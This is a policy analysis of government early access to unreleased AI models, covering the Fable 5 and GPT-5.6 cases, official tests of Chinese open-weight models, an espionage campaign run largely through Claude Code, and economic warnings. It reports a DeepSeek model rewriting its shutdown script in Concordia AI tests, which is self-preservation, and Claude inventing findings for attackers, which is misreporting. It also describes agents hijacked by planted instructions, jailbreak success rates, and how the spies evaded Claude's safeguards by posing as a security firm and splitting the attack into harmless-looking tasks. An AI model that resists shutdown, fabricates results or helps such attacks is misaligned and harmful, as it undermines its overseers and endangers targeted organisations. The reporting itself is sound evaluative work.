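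The request did not protect software for the full 13 days either, because Fable 5 returned on 1 July, five days into the preview. From then on, an attacker who could get past its safeguards had a model of the class that worried officials, even without GPT-5.6. Suppose defenders began repairs on 26 June and worked quickly (τ = 40 days). Under the formula in the worked example above, a 13-day delay would reduce total exposure from 40 days to about 29, while a five-day delay would reduce it only to about 35. In addition, 20 partners could repair only part of the software at risk.

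### What each intervention cost

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| How long the public waited | About 19 days | 13 days |
| Access during the restriction | None for customers | About 20 partners |
| Legal basis | Export-control directive | Informal request |
| Known repair | Filter for Amazon's jailbreak | Fixes for jailbreaks found by AISI |
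| Findings published by the government | None | None |

Withdrawing Fable 5 disrupted users more than restricting GPT-5.6 did, and the difference was larger than the gap between 19 and 13 days suggests. People waiting for GPT-5.6 could keep using the tools they already had, but Fable 5's customers had already started to rely on it. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it. Anthropic's older models remained available, but businesses that had built products around Fable 5 had to rework those products without notice.

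Defenders lost time in both cases. American organisations that used Mythos 5 to protect critical infrastructure went without it for two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for other Glasswing partners, including those abroad. In an open letter quoted by Steptoe, security leaders complained that the administration had "taken the best models away from defenders". Nolan reports that politicians in Britain and France saw the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI. The GPT-5.6 request gave foreign customers less reason to object, although it delayed their access too.

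It is unclear how long Fable 5 took to repair. The directive was withdrawn after 18 days, but Anthropic spent part of that time negotiating with officials and does not say when the new filter was ready. OpenAI had fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, while customers continued to use the product. A similar repair might have been possible here if Anthropic had agreed at once to block Amazon's technique and officials had allowed it a few days. The new filter does, however, block more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

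Neither intervention was transparent. Commerce did not publish its directive to Anthropic, and the public learned what was in it mainly from the company, reporters and lawyers. The request to OpenAI was less disruptive but harder to challenge, because there was no formal order for a customer such as Legion to take to court. The administration also gave conflicting accounts of whether it was approving models. When GPT-5.6 was about to launch, a White House official told Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." A week earlier, Lutnick had written that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

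A short preview would probably have made the Fable 5 withdrawal much less disruptive. If Anthropic had given the model to Amazon and a few other companies a week before launch, they would have had a good chance of finding the same jailbreak. Anthropic could then have trained the new filter before any customer depended on the model. This is a good argument for a staged release, but the people most likely to find the problem worked for companies. Officials would have helped if they had brought in testers Anthropic had overlooked, or settled beforehand which findings should delay the launch.

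Anthropic has since promised officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with help from its technical staff. It also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks. These promises could make the next review more useful, but Anthropic made them just as the government was lifting a restriction on its main product. A company can also keep its promises about access and still become more careful about what it volunteers. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government.

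### Two companies, two weeks apart

Besides their timing, the cases differed because Anthropic had been in conflict with the administration for months. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. A couple of weeks before the directive, the White House had also threatened export controls over a foreign telecoms company that had access to Mythos and, according to officials, ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Officials denied that the Pentagon dispute played any part. Even so, they might have given a company they trusted more time, such as a weekend, to fix the same jailbreak.

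The Fable 5 case probably also influenced the GPT-5.6 case. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios after the Fable 5 directive, and OpenAI received its request less than two weeks later. OpenAI's cooperation is therefore weak evidence that a polite request would work by itself.

The safest conclusion, because it depends little on these differences, is that taking a product away from people who rely on it will usually do more harm than making them wait for it. There is no public evidence that either intervention prevented an attack. CAISI could help clarify the security benefit by publishing how many serious flaws it found in GPT-5.6 between 26 June and 9 July, and when OpenAI fixed them. If it found none, the delay reassured officials but did not make the model safer.

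## Threats found only after release: DeepSeek and an AI-run spying campaign

American and British officials usually get open-weight models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai when everyone else does, so they can study them only after release. They also depend on monitoring to find out who is misusing American models, whether or not anyone tested those models before launch.

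### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when its R1 model set off a fall in American technology shares. On 30 September, CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the centre compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss) on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks.

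The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model matched V3.1's performance and cost 35% less on average.

The security results were more worrying. CAISI tested whether malicious instructions could divert agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks on a computer, from the user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

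The administration wanted a result that was unflattering to DeepSeek. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has also published findings that favour DeepSeek. In May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

When the evaluation came out, R1 had been available for more than eight months, R1-0528 for four, and V3.1 for about 40 days. Downlods of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000% since January. Many businesses had therefore chosen a DeepSeek model before the government told them how easy it was to hijack.

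### Faster tests in 2026

CAISI became quicker in 2026. The table shows when it published its results, jointly with AISI in the case of Kimi K3.

| Model (developer) | Weights available | Results published | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 days |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About a month at most |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
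| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Planned for 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 4 days *before* the weights |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | About 28 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | About 20 days |

Three of these results came after the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing reports on leading models, so the halt evidently did not cover all tests of Chinese models.

The V4 Pro evaluation shows why officials need their own tests. DeepSeek's figures put the model level with American models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public, which a developer could not have trained a model to do well on.

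CAISI used a method from educational testing to combine the results. The method gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ))). CAISI rescaled the scores so that a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

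Private testers can be faster than the government. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that by 25 June, nine days after the release of GLM-5.2, two security companies had found that it performed as well as leading American models on some cyber tasks. CAISI's broader tests took 22 days, and the centre published the results nine days later. CAISI (2026) judged the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. An official who relied on the companies' results would have learned of the threat sooner but might have overestimated it.

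Officials got something close to early access to Kimi K3, although nobody had negotiated it. Moonshot offered the model as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights 11 days later. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reached defenders four days before attackers could expect to download the model. The findings were mildly reassuring. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. It also failed to gain full control of the target for any of 41 known browser flaws, whereas the best models succeeded on about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

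Z.ai repeated this pattern in August by holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at exploiting flaws. After the delay, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, still got past the controls 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but CAISI also considered GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

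Such gaps between launching a model online and releasing its weights may become more common. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a 3 December policy under which DeepSeek will approve the two steps separately. Foreign officials could test the online version in the meantime, but it may behave better than the one people later download. In tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them.

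The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese account of its report. CAISI and AISI needed seven days to assess Kimi K3, even with a reduced set of tests, and the estimate of its overall cyber ability rested on a single benchmark. Three days would probably be enough for a rough warning, and a fuller assessment could follow a few weeks later.

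### What officials could still do

The usefulness of a result published after release depends on who is in danger. If a model is easy to hijack, the businesses that use it are at risk, and a warning 40 days after release still helps anyone who has yet to choose a model. A late warning is less useful when a model helps people break into computers, because attackers can start on the first day and their targets may not use the model at all.

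Officials have the most control over what the government buys. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports testing AI models before federal agencies buy them. Outside government, officials often don't know whom to warn. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track.

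An early warning can also go unheeded. The committee recalls that in 2012 a House panel called equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE a threat to American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay to remove it.

Officials' best warning of a dangerous open-weight model may come from closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reaches a similar figure for GLM-5.3 using Epoch AI's combined index. That would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of early 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview. But Fasano and colleagues think GLM-5.3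 already resembles Mythos Preview in one important respect, because it can build complete exploits by itself.

By December there was less room for disagreement. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that in AISI's tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a new simulated network in three of ten attempts, compared with two for Mythos 5, a difference too small to rank them. Each of Kimi's successful attacks cost about $42, and it refused none of the tasks. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners six months earlier.

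Early access to an American model can therefore help officials prepare for a Chinese model that they did not see before release. Suppose an open model with the same abilities appears 120 days after the closed one. Under the assumptions of the worked example above, slow repair (τ = 200 days) would leave 50% of the flaws open on that day if officials had early access to the closed model, and 62% if they relied on monitoring. With quick repair (τ = 40 days), the figures would be 3% and 9%. Officials have the four-month gap with or without early access, and it provides most of the protection if they act when the closed model appears. If they wait to test the open model, nobody will have repaired any flaws by the time attackers can download it.

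### A spying campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. It concluded with high confidence that a group working for the Chinese state was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to try to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the group targeted about 30, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

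The attackers chose the targets and built a system that directed several copies of Claude. The copies examined the targets' networks, looked for flaws and exploited them, collected passwords, and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to work for a security firm and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

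That division made each request hard to recognise as part of an attack, but the activity as a whole was unusual. At the attack's peak, the system sent thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

Over the next ten days the company banned accounts as it found them, told affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It does not say when it first contacted a government. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after noticing the activity.

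### Doubts about the report

Several security researchers were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own records. He also thought existing defences would probably catch the tools, since most were freely available. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned how attackers had got a model to do so much when ordinary users found it far harder to get such models to do what they asked.

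Beaumont's first objection is strong. Anthropic's 13-page report contains no such traces and names no victims, so outsiders can't check the account or use it to search for the same intruders. Anthropic may have had good reasons to protect victims or an investigation, but it could have given the traces to security teams in confidence, and perhaps did.

According to the report, Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. This answers part of Tentler's objection. The 80–90% figure covers only the hands-on work, which came after people had done the difficult job of designing the system.

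Anthropic corrected one error in its summary the day after publication. The summary had described "thousands of requests per second", a much higher rate than the full report gave. The notes on that correction don't address the missing evidence.

These doubts are mostly about how independently Claude acted and how new the methods were. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that usage records revealed a spying operation. Even if Claude did only half the work, Anthropic still found the accounts and closed them.

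### Could a test have predicted it?

The general direction was predictable from tests. Anthropic's evaluations had shown models' cyber abilities doubling in six months, but the company was still surprised by how quickly attackers used them on a large scale. Testers could also have discovered how the attackers got around the safeguards, which was by pretending to be security professionals and dividing a harmful task into harmless pieces. The first is an obvious trick, and a specialist team would naturally try the second.

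Testing the model by itself might still have misled officials. No model completed The Last Ones until Mythos Preview in April 2026, seven months after Anthropic discovered the campaign. A government that tested Claude on a similar simulation in the summer of 2025 would probably have seen it stall partway and concluded that it could not carry out a whole attack. The spies didn't need it to, because they could step in at the difficult points and supply other tools. Testers could imitate this more closely by having skilled hackers work with the model, as some already do, but that is slower and costs more.

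No capability test could have revealed that this group would attack these 30 organisations in September, which is the information a chemical company needs to find an intruder on its network. A general warning that models are getting better at hacking would have given the company a reason to improve its defences, but not to check them that week.

### Other misuse found through accounts

Companies have found propaganda as well as spying by watching how people use their models. In August 2024 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts an Iranian influence operation had used to write articles and social media comments.

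Testers could easily have established before release that ChatGPT could write a convincing news article, but this would not have been much use because every leading model and many people can do the same. OpenAI needed to know who was asking for the articles and why, which it could not learn by testing the model.

Monitoring can also help measure harm. OpenAI reported that the Iranian operation's social media posts had attracted little attention, so officials had less reason to treat the operation as urgent.

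Finding misuse this way has become routine. Malpedia, a German database of malware and hacking groups, links Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report to 37 of the groups the company tracks.

### Where monitoring fails

If the spies had used a downloaded model, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, after the campaign. So within nine months of the campaign's discovery, anyone could download a model that was probably at least as good at such attacks as the one the spies had used. A full run of The Last Ones cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with the Claude models.

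Modified copies make downloaded models even harder to follow. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on the sharing site Hugging Face alone. Although a skilled group needs only one copy, download figures still give officials a rough idea of which models to worry about. A month after its release in 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same stage, according to CAISI.

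Even with closed models, each company sees only the part of an operation that uses its own model. Anthropic acknowledges that it could observe only the use of Claude. If a group used one company's model to find flaws and another's to write the exploits, each company might see nothing alarming. Governments could help by comparing warnings from several companies with what their own intelligence agencies know.

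Officials can do this only if the companies tell them. Anthropic and OpenAI both chose to publish their findings, although doing so revealed that their products had helped spies and propagandists. If a company closed the accounts without telling anyone, officials would have incomplete information, and victims often don't know that an intruder used AI. Britain's planned rules on reporting AI-related breaches would help with attacks on critical infrastructure, if the operators notice them.

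Detection also comes after some of the harm. By the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the spies had taken data from several organisations and created hidden ways to return. Anthropic found signs that the spies had passed their access to other teams, and banning a Claude account does not remove those teams from a victim's network. Anthropic has not said when the first break-in happened, so outsiders cannot tell whether it took days or months to detect the campaign.

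## Markets, jobs and growth: early information for economic officials

There is no documented case of a treasury, central bank or labour ministry using an unreleased AI model to prepare for its economic effects. Economic officials have asked for early access, but mainly for computer security. Semafor's *US Treasury seeks access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* reports that in April 2026 the Treasury wanted to use it to look for software vulnerabilities. At the end of May, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that British banks still could not use Mythos to check their systems (Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*, 2026). Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have access, partly to avoid "competitive distortions" (Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026).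 That economic argument concerns fairness between companies rather than forecasting jobs or growth.

The American schemes for testing unreleased models also focus on security, and Britain has come closest to an economic version. In June 2026 its Treasury and its technology department set up the AI Economics Institute to study how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) includes a joint statement with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, who promise to share insights about how people in Britain use AI. The statement does not mention unreleased models. But the institute also plans to develop scenarios with AISI, which does test such models, so some early findings could reach Treasury economists that way. Those findings might not be very useful to them, because a model's score on a simulated break-in is a poor guide to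 how well it keeps a company's accounts.

Companies may also brief finance ministries in private. With no known case to examine, the best available method is to ask what officials could have done about past shocks with advance warning.

### Sudden falls in share prices

DeepSeek published R1 and its weights on 20 January 2025. American technology shares fell on Monday 27 January. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI models, lost 17% of its value, or about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. The Nasdaq fell by about 3% and the S&P 500 by about 1.5%. Investors feared that demand for expensive chips would drop if a Chinese company could build a leading model cheaply. Nvidia rose by 9% the next day and had regained most of the loss by 20 February.

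Anyone could download R1 for seven days before the fall, so officials did not need early access to see it. In December, DeepSeek had also published its low estimate of what it cost to train R1's underlying model. Investors therefore had most of the relevant facts but did not act on them until the Monday. A test in early January could have shown that R1 was good and cheap to run, but not when investors would notice or what they would conclude. Cheaper AI could just as well have increased demand for chips by getting more people to use it, and many investors soon adopted that view.

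Model tests would have helped officials even less in early 2026, when software shares fell. On 30 January Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, including one for legal tasks such as reviewing contracts. On 3 February Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, lost about 16% of its value. Software, data and investment companies together lost roughly $285 billion that day. The plug-ins were largely written instructions and connections to other software, and they ran on models that were already public. A government laboratory testing Anthropic's next model would have had no reason to examine them.

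It is also hard to say how much of the fall Anthropic caused. The software and services companies in the S&P 500 lost about $830 billion in market value in the week or so from 28 January, but more than $350 billion of that was Microsoft's loss on 29 January, after its quarterly results and a day before the plug-ins came out. Selling continued in bursts for most of February. IBM's shares fell 13% on 23 February, after Anthropic described how Claude could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still depend on. The next day, Thomson Reuters shares rose about 11% when Anthropic presented the company as a partner. An official who had known about both announcements in advance might still have wrongly predicted how investors would react to either one.

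On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, a larger one-day fall than the one DeepSeek set off, which left it about 12% below its October record. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), linked the fall to worries about how companies were financing AI, whether their spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. Testing an unreleased model might have helped officials a little in judging whether the spending would pay off, since better models should bring in more revenue, but they would have learned nothing from it about debts or elections.

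### What a week's notice could have done

If officials had known a week ahead that Nvidia's shares would fall 17% in a day, they could have asked banks which funds had borrowed heavily against technology shares, and prepared a public statement. They could also have asked clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers and collect collateral from both, whether their members could pay if prices dropped. These steps take days and involve a few dozen institutions, so a short warning is much more useful for a market shock than for repairing thousands of pieces of software.

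But there was not much harm to prevent. American exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and in January 2025 the index did not come close to that. Share prices are supposed to change when investors learn something, and officials have no good reason to stop them. A fall is dangerous if it forces a bank or fund to default and the losses spread to companies unrelated to AI.

Officials can look for that danger without seeing a model, by asking what would happen if AI shares fell by a third, whatever the cause. Analysts at the US Treasury seem to have done something similar. Raw Story's *Leaked report shows Trump admin knows of threat that may send 'shockwaves'* (2026) relays a report by the news site NOTUS on a draft that career staff had written by July. They concluded that AI companies were more deeply entrenched in the American economy than internet companies had been in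 the dotcom boom, and that a downturn would affect the stock market, private lenders, the companies financing data centres, cloud providers, chip manufacturers and utilities. The possible causes they named included changing financial conditions and missed productivity goals, and investors had worries of this kind in November.

The Treasury's draft came closest to a successful early warning about markets. According to NOTUS, it was based on an analysis of the companies' finances and of where the industry could stall. It did not predict a date, and it is unclear whether anyone acted on it. NOTUS notes that the administration had publicly expressed only confidence in the industry. The Treasury would have learned more from better records of who had lent to data centre developers than from a month of early access to the next Claude model.

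### Trading on advance knowledge

Early access to information that moves prices also gives people a chance to profit from it. Governments have long had this problem with economic statistics, and Britain has tried two ways of handling it.

Until 2017, British ministers and their advisers could see figures from the Office for National Statistics, such as inflation and unemployment, up to 24 hours before publication. More than 100 people could see some of the most sensitive figures early. Ministers valued the time to prepare a response, but statisticians had campaigned against the practice for years. Alexander Kurov, a finance professor at West Virginia University, had also found signs that the pound tended to move shortly before publication in the direction the figures then justified. John Pullinger, the head of the statistical service, ended early access to the office's figures from 1 July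 2017.

Kurov, Sancetta, Strasser and Wolfe had already looked for this pattern in the United States in *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News* (2019), which examined share-index and government-bond futures around 21 kinds of announcement that usually move markets. For seven of them, prices began to move in the correct direction about 30 minutes before the announcement. On average, this early movement made up about half of the total price change. The researchers thought leaks were part of the explanation, but some traders may have forecast the figures well from data they had collected themselves.

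The British decision allows a better test, because access ended on a known date. In *Drift Begone!*, Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe compared trading before and after the change and found that the early price movements disappeared. This does not prove that any particular official leaked, and the two periods differed in other ways. For example, the first included the Brexit referendum. But if skilled forecasters had caused the early movements, the movements should have continued after July 2017, because those forecasters could still make predictions.

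Knowledge of an unreleased AI model is harder to trade on than an early inflation figure. Traders know the minute an inflation figure will appear and roughly how markets will respond to a high one, whereas the DeepSeek fall came a week after the model's release. Still, someone who knew about the legal plug-in beforehand and correctly guessed the market's reaction could have made 16% in a day by betting against Thomson Reuters. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, so someone who learned early that a new Claude model was disappointing could now bet against those too.

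The period of secrecy is also much longer. Suppose 100 officials know about a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking on any given day, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak over d days is 1 − 0.999^(100 × d). That is about 10% over one day, as with the British statistics, and about 95% over the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. Cutting the list to 10 people lowers the 30-day figure to 26%. The one-in-a-thousand chance is invented, but with any similar figure the risk grows quickly as the list or the wait gets longer.

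American law already forbids federal employees to trade on what they learn in their jobs, although investigators have to find the trade and prove where the idea came from. Limiting access to a few people and banning them from trading AI shares would help. But an economic warning is useful only if officials pass it on to financial supervisors, banks or other ministries, which gives more people a chance to trade on it. That risk may be acceptable for a cyber warning, because the recipients can fix weaknesses in their systems. If banks were told that a model might hurt software companies, they could do little except sell those companies' shares, which would cause the fall in share prices they had been warned about.

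### From a capable model to a changed job

Employment responds much more slowly. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), describes the usual order of events with a technology that many industries can use. First the technology improves and its price falls, then firms invest in it and adopt it. Changes in productivity and employment show up in national statistics only after that.

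A model may be able to do work that is not worth paying it to do. METR, the evaluator whose staff work inside Anthropic, measures the length of tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. That length had been doubling every several months, but the measure covers software and machine-learning tasks and leaves out cost. To hand over a whole process, a firm has to connect the model to its own systems and make it reliable there, which is expensive and differs from firm to firm. The firm then pays for each use.

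Officials with early access could give an unreleased model a standard set of tasks in bookkeeping or customer service and record how often it succeeded and how much computing power it used. The developer could tell them the planned price. But they could not measure what it would cost an insurance company, for example, to reorganise its claims department to use the model.

A small calculation shows why the later stages matter. Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan estimates that 72% of current work tasks are exposed to AI, other software and some robotics, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates*. Suppose a quarter of the exposed tasks are worth automating, and the firms that automate them employ a fifth of all workers. The share of all tasks automated is then 0.72 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 3.6%. If an early test showed that 80% of tasks were exposed, the result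 would rise only to 4.0%. Doubling adoption would raise it to 7.2%, as would a cheaper or more reliable model that made half of the exposed tasks worth automating. An economist would therefore gain more from learning a model's reliability and price early than from learning which tasks it can attempt.

The UK government's prospectus for its new institute, *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), likewise says that current estimates of exposure rely mainly on which tasks AI might be able to perform, and that a fuller picture requires evidence of how firms actually use it. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee much the same in June, calling the gap between task-level results and economy-wide outcomes "the central analytical challenge".

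### What has happened to jobs so far

The broadest official review of the American evidence is a Federal Reserve staff paper from November 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that effects on the labour market "so far appear small and somewhat mixed", with some effect on people early in their careers and on a few narrow occupations. Productivity has grown faster in recent years, but most of the change came too early for generative AI, which produces text and images, to have caused it. Adoption is rising quickly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

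The clearest effects are in investment and prices. Investment in data centres has surged, memory chips and other inputs have become more expensive, and software prices have risen, perhaps partly because of new AI features. Carollo and colleagues find that these price rises were large enough to increase headline inflation. Central banks therefore first saw AI's effects through the cost of building it, which they could not have predicted from any test of a model's abilities.

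The paper reviews where things stood and explicitly leaves future effects aside. Carollo and colleagues did most of the analysis in June, the month Fable 5 came out, so it can't show what models of that class have done. They also expect that "most of the transition is likely still ahead of us". The paper appeared five months after the analysis, whereas officials may get 30 days with an unreleased model. Fed staff presumably knew their results in June, but a state employment agency that waited for the paper lost far more time than early access could have given it.

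Soto and colleagues came to similar conclusions in July. They sorted industries by how exposed they are to AI. Information, finance and professional services were the most exposed, and construction and hospitality were among the least. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but the trends have been fairly steady, and we would expect a recent change if AI had just begun to transform some of them. Experiments on single tasks consistently find gains, but a firm as a whole may gain less, for example because a programmer who writes code faster still has to wait for someone to review it.

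AI seems to affect young people more by reducing hiring than by increasing layoffs. Soto and colleagues cite research by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, who find that firms hire fewer junior workers but do not lay off many more. The change is hard to see in overall unemployment because graduates who are never hired do not appear in layoff figures, and those who give up looking for work do not count as unemployed. The drop in hiring may also do lasting damage, since people learn much of a trade in their first job.

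By contrast, Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes a study by Ramp, which handles company expenses, and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data. The firms that used AI most heavily increased their total and early-career staff by 10–12%. That does not fit the idea that AI is already replacing junior workers everywhere. But firms that are already growing have more money to spend on new tools, and a firm can grow by taking business from a competitor that then cuts jobs. Figures for AI adopters alone would miss those cuts.

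### Preparing for several futures

Some economists think officials should act before the data are conclusive. In July, more than 200 researchers and economists called for governments and technology companies to prepare for an upheaval from AI that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. The signatories include 15 Nobel laureates according to Reuters' *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), or 16 according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Among the signatories are Daron Acemoglu, who has long doubted predictions of a rapid transformation, and Simon Johnson, who chairs Britain's AI Economics Institute. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Korinek had joined Anthropic's economics team in March, and several other signatories work for AI companies.

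Two months later, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modeled three possible paths to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In their model, AI takes over a growing share of mental work, which raises productivity and leads displaced workers to seek jobs in other occupations. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. On the substantial path, it raises GDP by 8% and cuts employment in mental work by 4%. On the extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's mental work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five people who do such work are unemployed. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

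A finance minister can't plan one budget for all three paths, so any early sign of which one the economy is on would be valuable. Early access could help here in a way it can't with a single launch, because the paths differ in how quickly AI improves and how disruptive it is. A government that tested each new model from several companies on the same office tasks before release, and kept the results, would notice a change of pace sooner. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before is such a sign, though only for well-specified tasks. Having comparable results for all the models matters more than getting a month's head start on each.

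Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh has set up a task force on AI, jobs, productivity and interest rates, and has asked it about the next 6, 12 and 18 months and beyond. The group had not settled how quickly AI would spread, which workers it would affect most or how interest rates should respond, according to an EconoTimes article relaying a CNBC report of 21 November. Marc Andreessen, an investor and task force member, thinks regulation in fields such as health care, education and law will limit both job losses and growth. If he is right, a model's abilities would be a poor guide to employment in a large part of the economy.

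Another member, Chad Jones, co-wrote the three scenarios and was on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic. He knows the most detailed public projections well, and perhaps Anthropic's expectations too. But the Fed is also taking advice on AI from someone who works for a company with a large stake in that advice. Officials could rely less on such advisers if they had their own test results.

Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework of June 2026 proposes tying American policy to the unemployment rate (Anthropic, 2026). At about 5%, the government would mostly prepare, for example by giving people investment accounts, subsidising the wages of those who move to lower-paid jobs and making it easier to enter licensed occupations. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance and might regulate how fast firms replace workers. Beyond that, Anthropic says it is less certain, but its *Policy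 on the AI Exponential* considers new taxes and perhaps a basic income. The company has also committed $350 million to research and a fellowship programme.

With a fixed trigger, help can arrive without agreement on whether AI caused the unemployment. But unemployment rises late, and it may rise slowly if the main effect is that firms stop hiring beginners. Unemployment insurance generally does little for people who have not yet had a job. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for new entrants who cannot find work, but only in the tier for 10% unemployment. Anthropic also says governments should watch participation, wages and labour's share of income. Young people might fare better if one of those measures could trigger the payments.

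### Which warning comes first

| Source of warning | When officials get it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Test of an unreleased model | Up to about a month before launch | Whether firms will adopt it |
| A developer's usage records | Soon after people start using it | Other companies' models, and what happens to workers |
| US Census survey of firms | Every two weeks | How heavily each firm uses AI |
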